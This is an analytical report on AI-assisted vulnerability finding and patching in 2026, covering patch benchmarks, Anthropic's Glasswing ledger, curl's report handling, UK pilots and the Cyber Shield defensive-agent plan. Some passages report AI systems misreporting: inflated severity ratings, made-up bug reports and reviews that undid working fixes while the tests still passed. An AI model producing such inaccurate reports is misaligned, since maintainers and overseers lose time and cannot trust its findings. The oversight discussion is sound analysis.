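Most code review still depends on people. *Learning From Developers* (2026) found that people gave 92.7% of the feedback on proposed Linux patches, and automatic tools gave the rest. Much of the human feedback concerned design, which is hard to check with a test.

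### Newer models, repeated attempts and formal proof

One reply to these findings is that they describe old models. *PatchBench* provides a fairly direct comparison, because it ran GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same agent software, OpenHands. It also tested systems from the contest:

| Agent | Stopped the original crash | Also passed further checks of security and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
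| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, Team Atlanta's contest system | 92.0% | 48.4% |

Among patches that stopped the original crash, the share that failed the further checks fell from about 56% with GPT-5 to 41% with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. General-purpose agents have also overtaken the contest's winning system. But even with GPT-5.6 Sol, someone who checked only that the original crash had stopped would have accepted many bad patches. The 41% is not directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' rates, because their patches had also passed functional tests.

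Results are better on *PatchEval* (2025), where GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex repaired 193 of 230 vulnerabilities (84%) on the first try, according to results updated in July 2026. The researchers had revised tests that only one particular fix could pass, so earlier scores were probably too low. *PatchBench* uses different vulnerabilities and checks, and the same model's score of 59% there shows how much the apparent success rate depends on the test. *PatchBench* does not include the Astra models, which may do better on both benchmarks.

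Repeated attempts help if there is a way to separate good attempts from bad ones without relying on the model's own opinion. Iranmanesh and colleagues required each patch to withstand the new attacks that their second agent had found. On attacks that neither agent had seen, the final patches blocked 84.7%, compared with 78.1% for patches that Claude Code wrote in a single pass. The share of attacks that still worked fell by about 30%, with no human reviewer during the repair. But if the attacking agent finds no more attacks, it may not have searched long enough.

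Asking a model to recheck its patches is less reliable. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an AI review changed 86 of 405 patches that passed the tests both before and after it. In a separate comparison on 44 tasks, the agent had solved 33 before review, 32 after an ordinary review and 33 after a review with special guidance. Some reviews undid a working repair while all the older tests still passed.

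Formal proof offers a stronger guarantee than testing. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. A person or an AI system then constructs a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input, and a small piece of software checks each step. The reviewer does not have to trust whoever wrote the proof or guess which inputs the tests missed.

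Supplying a proof with each patch would work best for flaws that look much the same in every program. "Never read outside the memory set aside for this data" is a useful requirement for almost any program, and proving that a patched program meets it would rule out both other attacks on the same flaw and new flaws of that kind. An expert could check the proof in almost no time, and in the example above, saving that time matters more than making the patches more accurate. None of the rates above come from patches with such proofs, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

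A proof covers only what the specification includes. The generated PHP patch stops the crash, so it would meet a specification that required only that the function never crash, but it would refuse input that the developers wanted the function to accept. To catch that error, the specification would have to state which inputs the function should accept and what it should return. Developers often haven't written this down, and the AI systems in these studies often guessed it wrong. With formal proof, people would therefore have less code to read but would have to record more decisions about what the program is for.

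## Anthropic's ledger of AI-found flaws and the shortage of fixes

Outside contests, too, AI models find flaws faster than people can deal with them. Anthropic uses Claude to search open-source software for flaws and publishes running totals on a dashboard. By 2 November 2026, its models had found 37,966 possible flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, and the maintainers had patched 629.

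### What the ledger records

The dashboard includes a ledger, a public list of the flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Most entries show little more than a hash, a string of characters computed from the flaw's description. Nobody can work out the flaw from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check that the company has not changed it. Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw only after giving the maintainer time to write a patch.

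VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is a critical review of these figures by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the number of entries with each status. The meanings below follow Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) where it defines them:

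| Status | Entries | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-disclosure | 193 | Anthropic has not yet told the maintainer |
| Disclosed | 4,866 | Anthropic has told the maintainer |
| Fixed | 217 | The ledger lists the flaw as repaired |
| Duplicate | 1,654 | Anthropic had already listed the same flaw in another entry |
| Withdrawn | 419 | Anthropic retracted the entry, for example because the flaw was already known |

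"Disclosed" here means only that the maintainer has the report, as someone noted in May on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). Security specialists often use the word to mean making a flaw public. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, although Poireault describes the 5,276 entries in the top three rows as validated vulnerabilities.

### Why 217 fixes is not a success rate

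Dividing the 217 fixed entries by the total number of fixed and disclosed entries gives a repair rate of about 4%, which understates the true rate. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of VulnCheck's review with the dashboard, notes that Anthropic separately counts 629 flaws as patched, which gives a rate of about 12%. Anthropic does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that an entry stays marked "disclosed" after the repair until Anthropic is ready to reveal the details.

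Recent progress also looks different depending on the count used. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixed entries in November than in September. But the dashboard's wider count of patched flaws rose by 208 in about two months, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) quoted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

Also, more than half of the disclosed entries had been added to the ledger since early September, so maintainers who meant to fix them all might not have finished. But that doesn't explain the whole shortage. Anthropic had already reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had been for those, about 60% would have remained unpatched more than five months later, though that share includes any reports Anthropic has since withdrawn or marked as duplicates.

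Comparing the 217 with all 37,966 findings, as VulnCheck does, is even less informative, because Anthropic counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw as a finding before anyone has checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, or about 17%, and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic gives priority to the most serious findings, so this rate may not apply to the rest. The confirmed findings also include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, so the 94.2% measures how often the fault exists but is a poor guide to how often a report is new or worth acting on.

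VulnCheck is right that duplicates make the headline total less impressive. They account for 23% of the ledger, so the models have probably found far fewer than 37,966 different flaws. But the rise in duplicates doesn't show that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, as VulnCheck infers, because Anthropic defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of its own findings. Garrity found better evidence for VulnCheck's worry in September: maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

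Part of the backlog is at Anthropic. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates or not worth reporting, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has confirmed many flaws it has lacked the capacity to report.

The ledger also leaves out the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products with Anthropic's models. It therefore covers only the part of Project Glasswing in which the people who find the flaws cannot fix them themselves.

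### Anthropic's response

Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared, but it had addressed the main complaint a month earlier. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it wrote that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". On its dashboard, Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than its confirmation rate, but says this number lags because patches take a long time to create.

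Anthropic's remedy is OSS Scanner, a service that scans projects that sign up and sends them reports that no person has reviewed. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. By October, Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for all its findings. It later lowered its totals after learning that many reported flaws duplicated its other findings, so some maintainers had probably read about the same flaw twice.

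VulnCheck objects that this arrangement moves the checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. It does, but maintainers join by choice and can often judge a report faster than an outside firm because they know the code. The arrangement makes sense for projects with people to spare. At most others, unchecked reports would pile up with the maintainers instead of with Anthropic.

### One flaw from report to installation

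In the autumn of 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a serious flaw in curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In the worst case, a hostile server could have run its own code on a user's machine. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, documents the project's work in unusual detail, so readers can follow the repair.

Tong's report came with a working demonstration, which Stenberg praised. AI now produces such demonstrations with little effort, but to confirm a flaw the team still has to decide whether the behaviour is a security problem, an ordinary bug or something the developers intended. Stenberg (2025) writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that this takes from hours to several days and usually involves several members of the security team, which had seven people at the time.

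The team then rated the flaw's severity as "high", a rating it had given only twice since 2021. It decided against "critical" because an attack needed an unlikely combination of conditions and would probably only crash the program. That judgement depends on how people use curl, which a model cannot infer from the code. Among the flaws in Anthropic's ledger that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A rating does little to help a maintainer decide what to fix first when nearly every flaw is rated high or critical.

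Tong reported the flaw privately to the maintainer, but deciding when to tell everyone else took more thought. On 7 October, Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that a serious flaw existed but withheld the details for a week so that attackers would not learn how to exploit it before a fix was available.

In the October slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) notes that fixing a flaw is usually quick once the team has confirmed it. Models can draft patches, but people still have to check them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two 2026 models on six difficult vulnerabilities and found that few patches fully fixed the flaw without changing how the program behaved.

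The curl team released the repair on 14 October, six weeks after the previous release instead of the usual eight, so a single serious report also brought forward much work on other flaws. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*, the team published 24 vulnerabilities that day. Stenberg also prepared new versions of three older branches for users who could not move to the latest one, which took 55 patches.

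The team could not control the remaining step, installation. CERT-FR, the French government's response team, announced the flaws the same day in *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Curl* (2026), but a notice only protects users if someone acts on it. An earlier curl flaw shows how long this can take. According to curl (2026), the project received the report on 5 August and released the fix on 2 September. When Debian, a widely used operating system, was already packaging a test version of curl's October release, its *CVE-2026-18924* page still listed two Debian releases as vulnerable. The flaw had low severity, so Debian may have had good reason not to hurry.

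AI helped most with the early steps, finding and demonstrating this flaw. The later steps needed people who knew how others use curl, or who had the authority to change it.

### False reports and accurate ones

Until early 2026, curl's main problem with AI was made-up bug reports. Stenberg's slides describe one about a function that did not exist and a crash that had never happened. The project stopped paying for reports at the start of February to remove the incentive to invent them.

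Report quality then improved sharply. In *ignore the slop*, published in October, Stenberg (2026) writes that invented reports had almost disappeared since spring, although every recent report had involved AI to some extent. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that the maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js, other widely used projects, supported this account.

The number of reports also rose. In September 2025, curl received three or four a week. Stenberg, quoted in Willison (2026), said it received more than one a day by May 2026. In one week of October 2026 it received about ten a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If each report takes two hours to handle, ten a day take 140 hours a week, the full-time work of three or four people.

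Better reports also increased the total work because they take longer to assess. A maintainer can close a report on seeing that it describes a function that does not exist, but has to investigate an accurate description of strange behaviour, even if the behaviour turns out to be harmless. The team cannot ignore the reports, because some describe real vulnerabilities.

In November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the team's verdicts:

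| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner identified a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, but only 5 (11%) were vulnerabilities. The team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so it would probably have accepted more of these reports a year earlier. Even so, 80% of the scanner's reports were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in 2026. VulnCheck's review, written before the team had finished, cites 19 rejections among 34 reports.

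Someone has to read every report, as the completely wrong one shows. It recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Some of the other suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them on 18 November.

Because it was receiving so many reports, curl began handling flaws of low and medium severity in public on 26 October, while keeping more serious ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hopes that more people will help to assess and repair the less serious flaws. Attackers will also see them earlier, a loss of security that the project has accepted because it has too few people to do the work privately.

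### Searching inside an organisation

Organisations that search their own systems avoid some of these problems, because the people who receive the findings can act on them. Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and a government department, held weekly sessions in which government teams used AI models to scan their published code. AISI spent two weeks searching a test copy of its own research platform. The government also ran Project DROMOS, a pilot planned to last four weeks, and extended it to live systems.

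Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* and AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* give fuller results than Martin's brief account of DROMOS:

| Exercise | What it found | What was fixed | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-scanning sessions | 407 findings in nine organisations | All critical weaknesses | Departmental teams, with specialists from AISI and the NCSC |
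| AISI's search | Several critical flaws, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users | The flaws AISI describes | AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams |
| Project DROMOS | "Hundreds of potential security issues", some critical | No published figure | No published details |

DROMOS may include the code-scanning sessions, since both involved the NCSC and a pilot of about a month. Adding their totals could therefore count some results twice.

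The code-scanning sessions cost £13,000 in model use, or about £32 per finding, and AISI spent less than £1,000. Neither figure includes salaries. Departments already knew about some of the 407 findings and had other protections in place. In one team, a person checked every line of the AI system's results and dealt with the false reports.

AISI compared three ways of searching for flaws. Having a model read the source code was the easiest to start but took the most staff time in the end. It produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were exaggerated, described deliberate design choices or concerned problems that another part of the system already prevented, and only AISI's most experienced engineers could sort them. The other two methods, an agent working by itself in the test copy and a researcher directing a model step by step, gave more conclusive results. For example, when an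 agent reaches data it should not be able to read, that largely proves the flaw is real.

One model combined five steps into an attack that AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed. The attack cost less than £150 in model use. AISI's more advanced monitoring detected the agents' activity, but a basic commercial alarm system detected none of it. The exercise also revealed a weakness in detection, which a list of software flaws would not have included.

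The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that how teams divided up the task mattered more than which leading model they used. If so, organisations without access to Mythos can do much of this work with other models, but they still need people who know their systems. The centre also warns that "finding isn't the same as fixing", because every finding still had to go through the departments' normal repair process. It reports that no critical weakness remained open, but gives no figure for less serious ones.

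### What the 2026 totals show

The shortage of fixes matters more as the number of known flaws grows. Clubic (2026) reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. VulnCheck attributes only 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the total it had counted by 9 November.

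Attackers exploited about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities. That share has stayed roughly the same while the total has more than doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has more than doubled too. British officials had seen no matching rise in exploitation by early November, but attackers can use more flaws without attacking more organisations. One flaw in a common product can also expose thousands of organisations, and the share covers only the exploitation that somebody noticed.

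VulnCheck has found attackers using only two of Anthropic's 442 vulnerabilities, so it doubts that the flaws are as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. If attackers used them at the general rate of 1.4%, the number would be about six. The difference could be due to chance, or the flaws could be less useful to attackers. Maintainers could also have repaired them before attackers knew about them, which was the purpose of the project.

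Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Martin reported that the Linux project patched more than a thousand in the same month. The slow progress on Anthropic's ledger therefore does not show that AI-assisted defence is failing everywhere. Microsoft owns its code, pays people to repair it and has an established way to send updates to customers, while many of the 680 projects on the ledger have only a few maintainers.

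These totals don't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Most of the flaws existed before anyone recorded them, so a higher count can mean that software is becoming safer. The danger can also rise for a while, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Stenberg has noticed that researchers with AI tools start looking for related mistakes as soon as curl publishes a set of fixes, and attackers can do the same. A better measure would compare how long organisations take to install fixes with how long attackers take to exploit the flaws, but the annual counts include neither.

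According to Martin, the NCSC found that even state-linked attackers often got in through flaws that already had a patch. Finding more flaws would not have helped those victims. The agency still expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they own their systems and can change them, but it warns that using this advantage will take investment and discipline. The advantage is clearest in cases like AISI's, where the same organisation could find, judge and repair a flaw. The maintainers of curl can change their own code, but they can't update the billions of copies that other people run.

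## Britain's Cyber Shield and automatic response to attacks

Until an organisation fixes its flaws, its security depends on detecting and stopping intruders. Britain plans to automate part of this work with Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that would detect attacks and respond to them. The government has funded a first phase, but when it announced the funding it did not say how far the agents would act without human direction.

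### The plan and its first phase

The NCSC is developing Cyber Shield with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* describes a plan in which "red" agents would probe an organisation's systems for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend them. The agents would also share what they learned, so that lessons from an attack on one organisation could help protect others.

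On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £60 million for the project, including a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and security innovators. Martin reported that the £60 million pays for the first phase. The NCSC will supply the platform and information about threats. Security companies and open-source developers will build the agents, which will run inside organisations across the country. The agents' first task is to detect and block attacks.

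That is less than the NCSC described in July, when it also wanted agents to repair weaknesses. Leaving repair until later makes sense because an owner can usually lift a mistaken block within minutes, but a faulty patch may go unnoticed for months. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* likewise describes a plan to identify vulnerabilities and threats first and move towards automated repair later.

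Much of the rest is still a plan. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* separates functions that existed in July from those that needed research, and later announcements fill in some of the gaps:

| Activity | Status |
|---|---|
| Automated scanning of British networks | Already existed in some form in July |
| AI searches for flaws in government systems | Pilots have run, one of them on live systems |
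| Agents that detect and block attacks in many organisations | First phase funded in October |
| Regulatory sandbox, a scheme for trying out security agents under special rules | The government is working out what it should cover |
| Fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities | Did not exist in July |

The pilots are the closest thing to a working Cyber Shield, but they looked for flaws and did not respond to attacks. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre plans a second phase that would cover more departments and code that is not public.

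The NCSC gave no timeline for its July plan. In May, Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, had spoken of an operational system within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. Organisations attacked by AI agents in autumn 2026 may therefore have to wait until 2031 for the complete system.

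### The case for speed

The NCSC justifies the project by pointing to the speed of attacks, which leaves less time to detect and respond to them. In some of the autumn intrusions, attackers gained privileged access within three hours. An organisation whose security staff work only in the daytime could lose control of its network overnight, so there is a good case for letting software respond before they arrive.

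MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) objects that attacks moved at machine speed long before AI agents existed. WannaCry, a malicious program from 2017, spread from computer to computer without human help and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million machines. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw WannaCry used about two months earlier, so most victims needed to install patches promptly more than they needed a faster response.

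The comparison holds for attacks that use familiar weaknesses, including nearly all those the NCSC saw in the autumn. It is weaker for an agent that changes its approach after a failure. WannaCry repeated one method, so a fixed rule could stop it once defenders understood that method. Defenders may need a response that can also adapt to stop an agent that does.

### Which actions a person would approve

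The published plans set no single limit on the agents' authority. According to Computer Weekly, the agents would work within parameters set by their owners, government bodies or regulators, and might not need human intervention. A water company and a bank could therefore give the same agent different powers. The Treasury did not say when the tools would be deployed or how much human oversight they would have (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*).

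The NCSC has been cautious elsewhere. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence*, guidance the NCSC co-wrote with the Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies, calls human oversight essential. Oversight can mean either approving each action or setting limits beforehand and reviewing the results, but only the second allows a response in seconds.

As Martin reported, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026) that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He considered agentic defence not yet ready to be relied on, and advised organisations to start with low-risk uses. He proposed judging the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

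These measures give a rough idea of where human approval is likely to remain. The first example below is Chismon's. The others, and the levels of authority, are illustrations:

| Action | What a mistake would do | Reasonable authority |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising threat reports for analysts | Mislead a reader, who can check the original | Agent alone |
| Disconnecting one office laptop | Interrupt one person's work for an hour | Agent alone, with review afterwards |
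| Blocking a web address for every participating organisation | Cut thousands of people off from a legitimate service | Agent alone only if the address is on a checked list |
| Patching the system that staff use to connect from home | Lock out staff, possibly including those who could undo the patch | Person approves after a test |
| Disconnecting a hospital's patient records | Delay treatment, with harm that nobody can reverse | Person approves |

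An agent could be equally accurate in all five cases and still deserve different authority in each.

### Why most alarms are false

Automatic response is risky partly because attacks make up a tiny share of network activity. Suppose a network records a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and 10 of them are hostile. A detector that catches 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will raise about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones each day, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

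Stefan Axelsson described this problem for intrusion detection in 1999, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and Its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore the base rate, which is how common attacks are. Axelsson's example had a million records a day, 20 of which came from attacks. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught all 20 could wrongly flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless records.

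In general, with h hostile and b harmless events:

share of alarms that are real = h·d ÷ (h·d + b·f)

Here d is the share of hostile events that the detector catches and f is the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags. Because b is so much larger than h, the result depends almost entirely on f:

| Hostile events caught | Harmless events flagged | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
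|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

Real intrusions are somewhat easier to find than single events. An intruder usually leaves several traces, and three weak alarms about the same machine can be much stronger evidence than one. This helps only if the alarms have different causes. New office software, for example, can set off the same three alarms on every machine where someone installs it.

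AI agents could help by investigating alarms. If a person needs ten minutes to check each of the 1,010 daily alarms, checking them all will take 168 hours a day, or the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts. If an agent examines the alarms first, correctly dismissing 99% of the false ones and keeping 95% of the real ones, about 19 a day will reach a person. Roughly half of those will be real, and checking all of them will take just over three hours. However, the agent will also dismiss a real attack about every other day.

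Those rates are probably optimistic, because the harmless events that the detector wrongly flagged are the ones that look most like attacks, and the agent may misclassify them too. An agent that sorts alarms for people can be useful with an error rate that would be unacceptable if it acted on the alarms itself. In the same example, an agent that blocked everything it classified as hostile would make about ten wrong blocks a day. If one in a hundred disrupted something important, the organisation would suffer a serious interruption about every ten days.

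### What a wrong block costs

A false alarm that goes to an analyst wastes a few minutes, whereas a false alarm that triggers a block interrupts somebody's work. Whether the block is worth the risk depends on the chance p that the alarm is real, the loss L that a correct block would prevent, and the cost C of a wrong one. Blocking is better than doing nothing when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If 1% of alarms are real, an automatic response is worthwhile only if the loss it prevents in a real attack is more than 99 times the cost of responding to a false alarm. Wrongly disconnecting a laptop might cost £100 in lost work, so a real intrusion would have to threaten losses of more than £9,900. Wrongly stopping a production line might cost £1 million, so the threshold would be £99 million, or £1 million if half of the alarms were real. In a hospital, a mistake may also harm a patient's health, which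 nobody can sensibly express in pounds.

An agent usually has options between a full block and doing nothing. It could limit what a suspicious account can reach, or ask the account's user to log in again, while a person investigates. These partial measures still slow an intruder down, and they do less harm if the agent is wrong. They are probably the best early use for Cyber Shield's blocking agents where a full disconnection would be dangerous.

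A shared platform also allows one mistake to affect many organisations at once. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted hospitals and airlines. No attacker or AI agent was involved. A national defence system could cause the same kind of failure if it distributed an instruction to block something legitimate. Attackers might try to provoke such a mistake, because a defender who disconnects a vital system causes the disruption they want.

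Chismon argued that an attacker usually loses little when an exploit fails and can clearly tell when one succeeds. Defenders often get no clear signal that their work has succeeded, but everyone notices when a defensive action goes wrong. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a defensive mistake that shut down the company's IT, except that they would know whom to blame for the mistake.

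### Tests of agents that investigate and defend

Published tests show more about whether agents can understand or resist an attack than about how often they would block something harmless. *ExCyTIn-Bench*, published in 2025 by researchers at Microsoft and several universities, tested how well agents could investigate eight simulated attacks on a company's cloud systems. The agents had to answer 589 questions about the attacks by searching 57 tables of logs without human help. On a scale from 0 to 1, with credit for partial answers, the models averaged 0.249 and the best scored 0.368.

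Those models are well over a year old, and current ones would probably do much better. But the format made the task easier in one way, because every question concerned a real attack. An analyst with 1,000 false alarms first has to work out whether there is anything to investigate.

Other researchers train defensive agents by trial and error in simulated networks. Dotterrer and colleagues report that these agents are good at quick choices, such as which machine to isolate, but do poorly when a task depends on context or the network is unfamiliar. This would seriously limit a national system, whose agents would have to work in thousands of differently built networks. Agents based on language models may cope better with unfamiliar networks because they can read documentation and logs, but they also make the kinds of mistakes described in earlier sections.

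In the 2025 contests in which AI agents attacked and defended at the same time, the defending agents patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities when patching was the only requirement. Their success rate fell by more than half, to 23.9%, when the service also had to stay available, and to 15.2% when they also had to prevent every intrusion.

The 2026 experiments in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* were more encouraging. Attackers succeeded less often when AI agents did the defending, which is good evidence that automatic response can stop some attacks without a person. But the experiments measured protected machines and flags, and don't show how many legitimate users the same actions would have cut off.

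Both experiments also avoided the base-rate problem, because an attacker was always present. An agent that treats everything unusual as hostile can do well under those conditions but be unusable in an office with two real attacks a year, where most of its alarms would be false.

A more informative test would run an agent for several months on a busy network and record every block it would have made, while people kept control of the real decisions. Researchers could add a few simulated attacks to see what it missed. The organisation would then know how often the agent was wrong before giving it any authority. Cyber Shield's first partners, the security teams of government and critical industries, would be well placed to run these trials and publish the results.

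### Do defenders have a structural advantage?

In its 2026 annual review, the NCSC argued that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" as AI changes cyber security. Martin reported that the NCSC based this on defenders' control of the systems under attack, which lets them add sensors and logs to record activity, alter the systems and decide what counts as normal use.

An owner can give a defending agent access to every log, while an intruder has to discover the network piece by piece. The owner can also reduce false alarms by restricting what counts as normal activity. If a payroll server communicates with only two other machines, any third connection is suspicious, and the detector no longer has to classify a million varied events. This lowers the false-alarm rate, f, which matters most in the base-rate calculation, and an attacker can't do anything comparable.

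In September, however, Chismon had described an imbalance in the attackers' favour. The two positions can be reconciled, because the annual review concerns what owners could do with their systems, while Chismon was writing about how freely each side can use AI now. Dotterrer and colleagues similarly note that one person can deploy an attacking agent with little equipment, while a defending agent needs integration, validation and coordination across an organisation. The NCSC also warned that the defenders' advantage "is not a given".

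Slow patching is the plainest reason to doubt that British organisations are using their power to change their own systems. That power helps little if a change takes months, and the NCSC reports that even state-linked attackers often get in through flaws with an available patch. Some of the delay is reasonable, since a patch can break something, but much of it is due to money and priorities. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap". Better agents would do little to shorten the delay unless organisations also let them install patches or paid people to do it.

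Old equipment weakens the advantage in a different way, because its owner may be unable to change it. A factory controller whose maker no longer supports it will get no more patches and may have no room for monitoring software. The owner can preserve part of the advantage by restricting which machines connect to the controller and watching its traffic from outside, but blocking the wrong connection could stop the machinery the agent was supposed to protect.

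Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old infrastructure and patching timelines would keep cyber defence from working at true machine speed. Michael Jepson, head of penetration testing at CybaVerse, added that organisations commonly have weak passwords and poor visibility of their own systems. Both work for companies that sell security services, but their account agrees with the NCSC's. Poor visibility especially weakens the structural argument, because it means that many owners have not set up monitoring on their systems. When AISI's agents attacked a copy of its research platform, the institute's advanced monitoring detected them but a basic commercial alarm system did not.

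It is harder for an owner to stop an attacker from trying again after a failure. Suppose each attempt to break in has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the attacker shut out. The attacker then has about a 17% chance of getting in before being shut out. If the attacker needs only a new account and a few pounds' worth of computing to start again, the chance of at least one success in five such campaigns is about 60%.

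This calculation assumes that the defender learns nothing between campaigns. If the defender closes the route that the attacker tried, each new campaign is less likely to succeed. If other organisations close it too, a failed attack on one target also makes the others harder to attack. Cyber Shield's information sharing could therefore limit repeated attacks more than faster blocking at any one organisation. This would need good checks, because a shared false alarm would lead every organisation to block something harmless.
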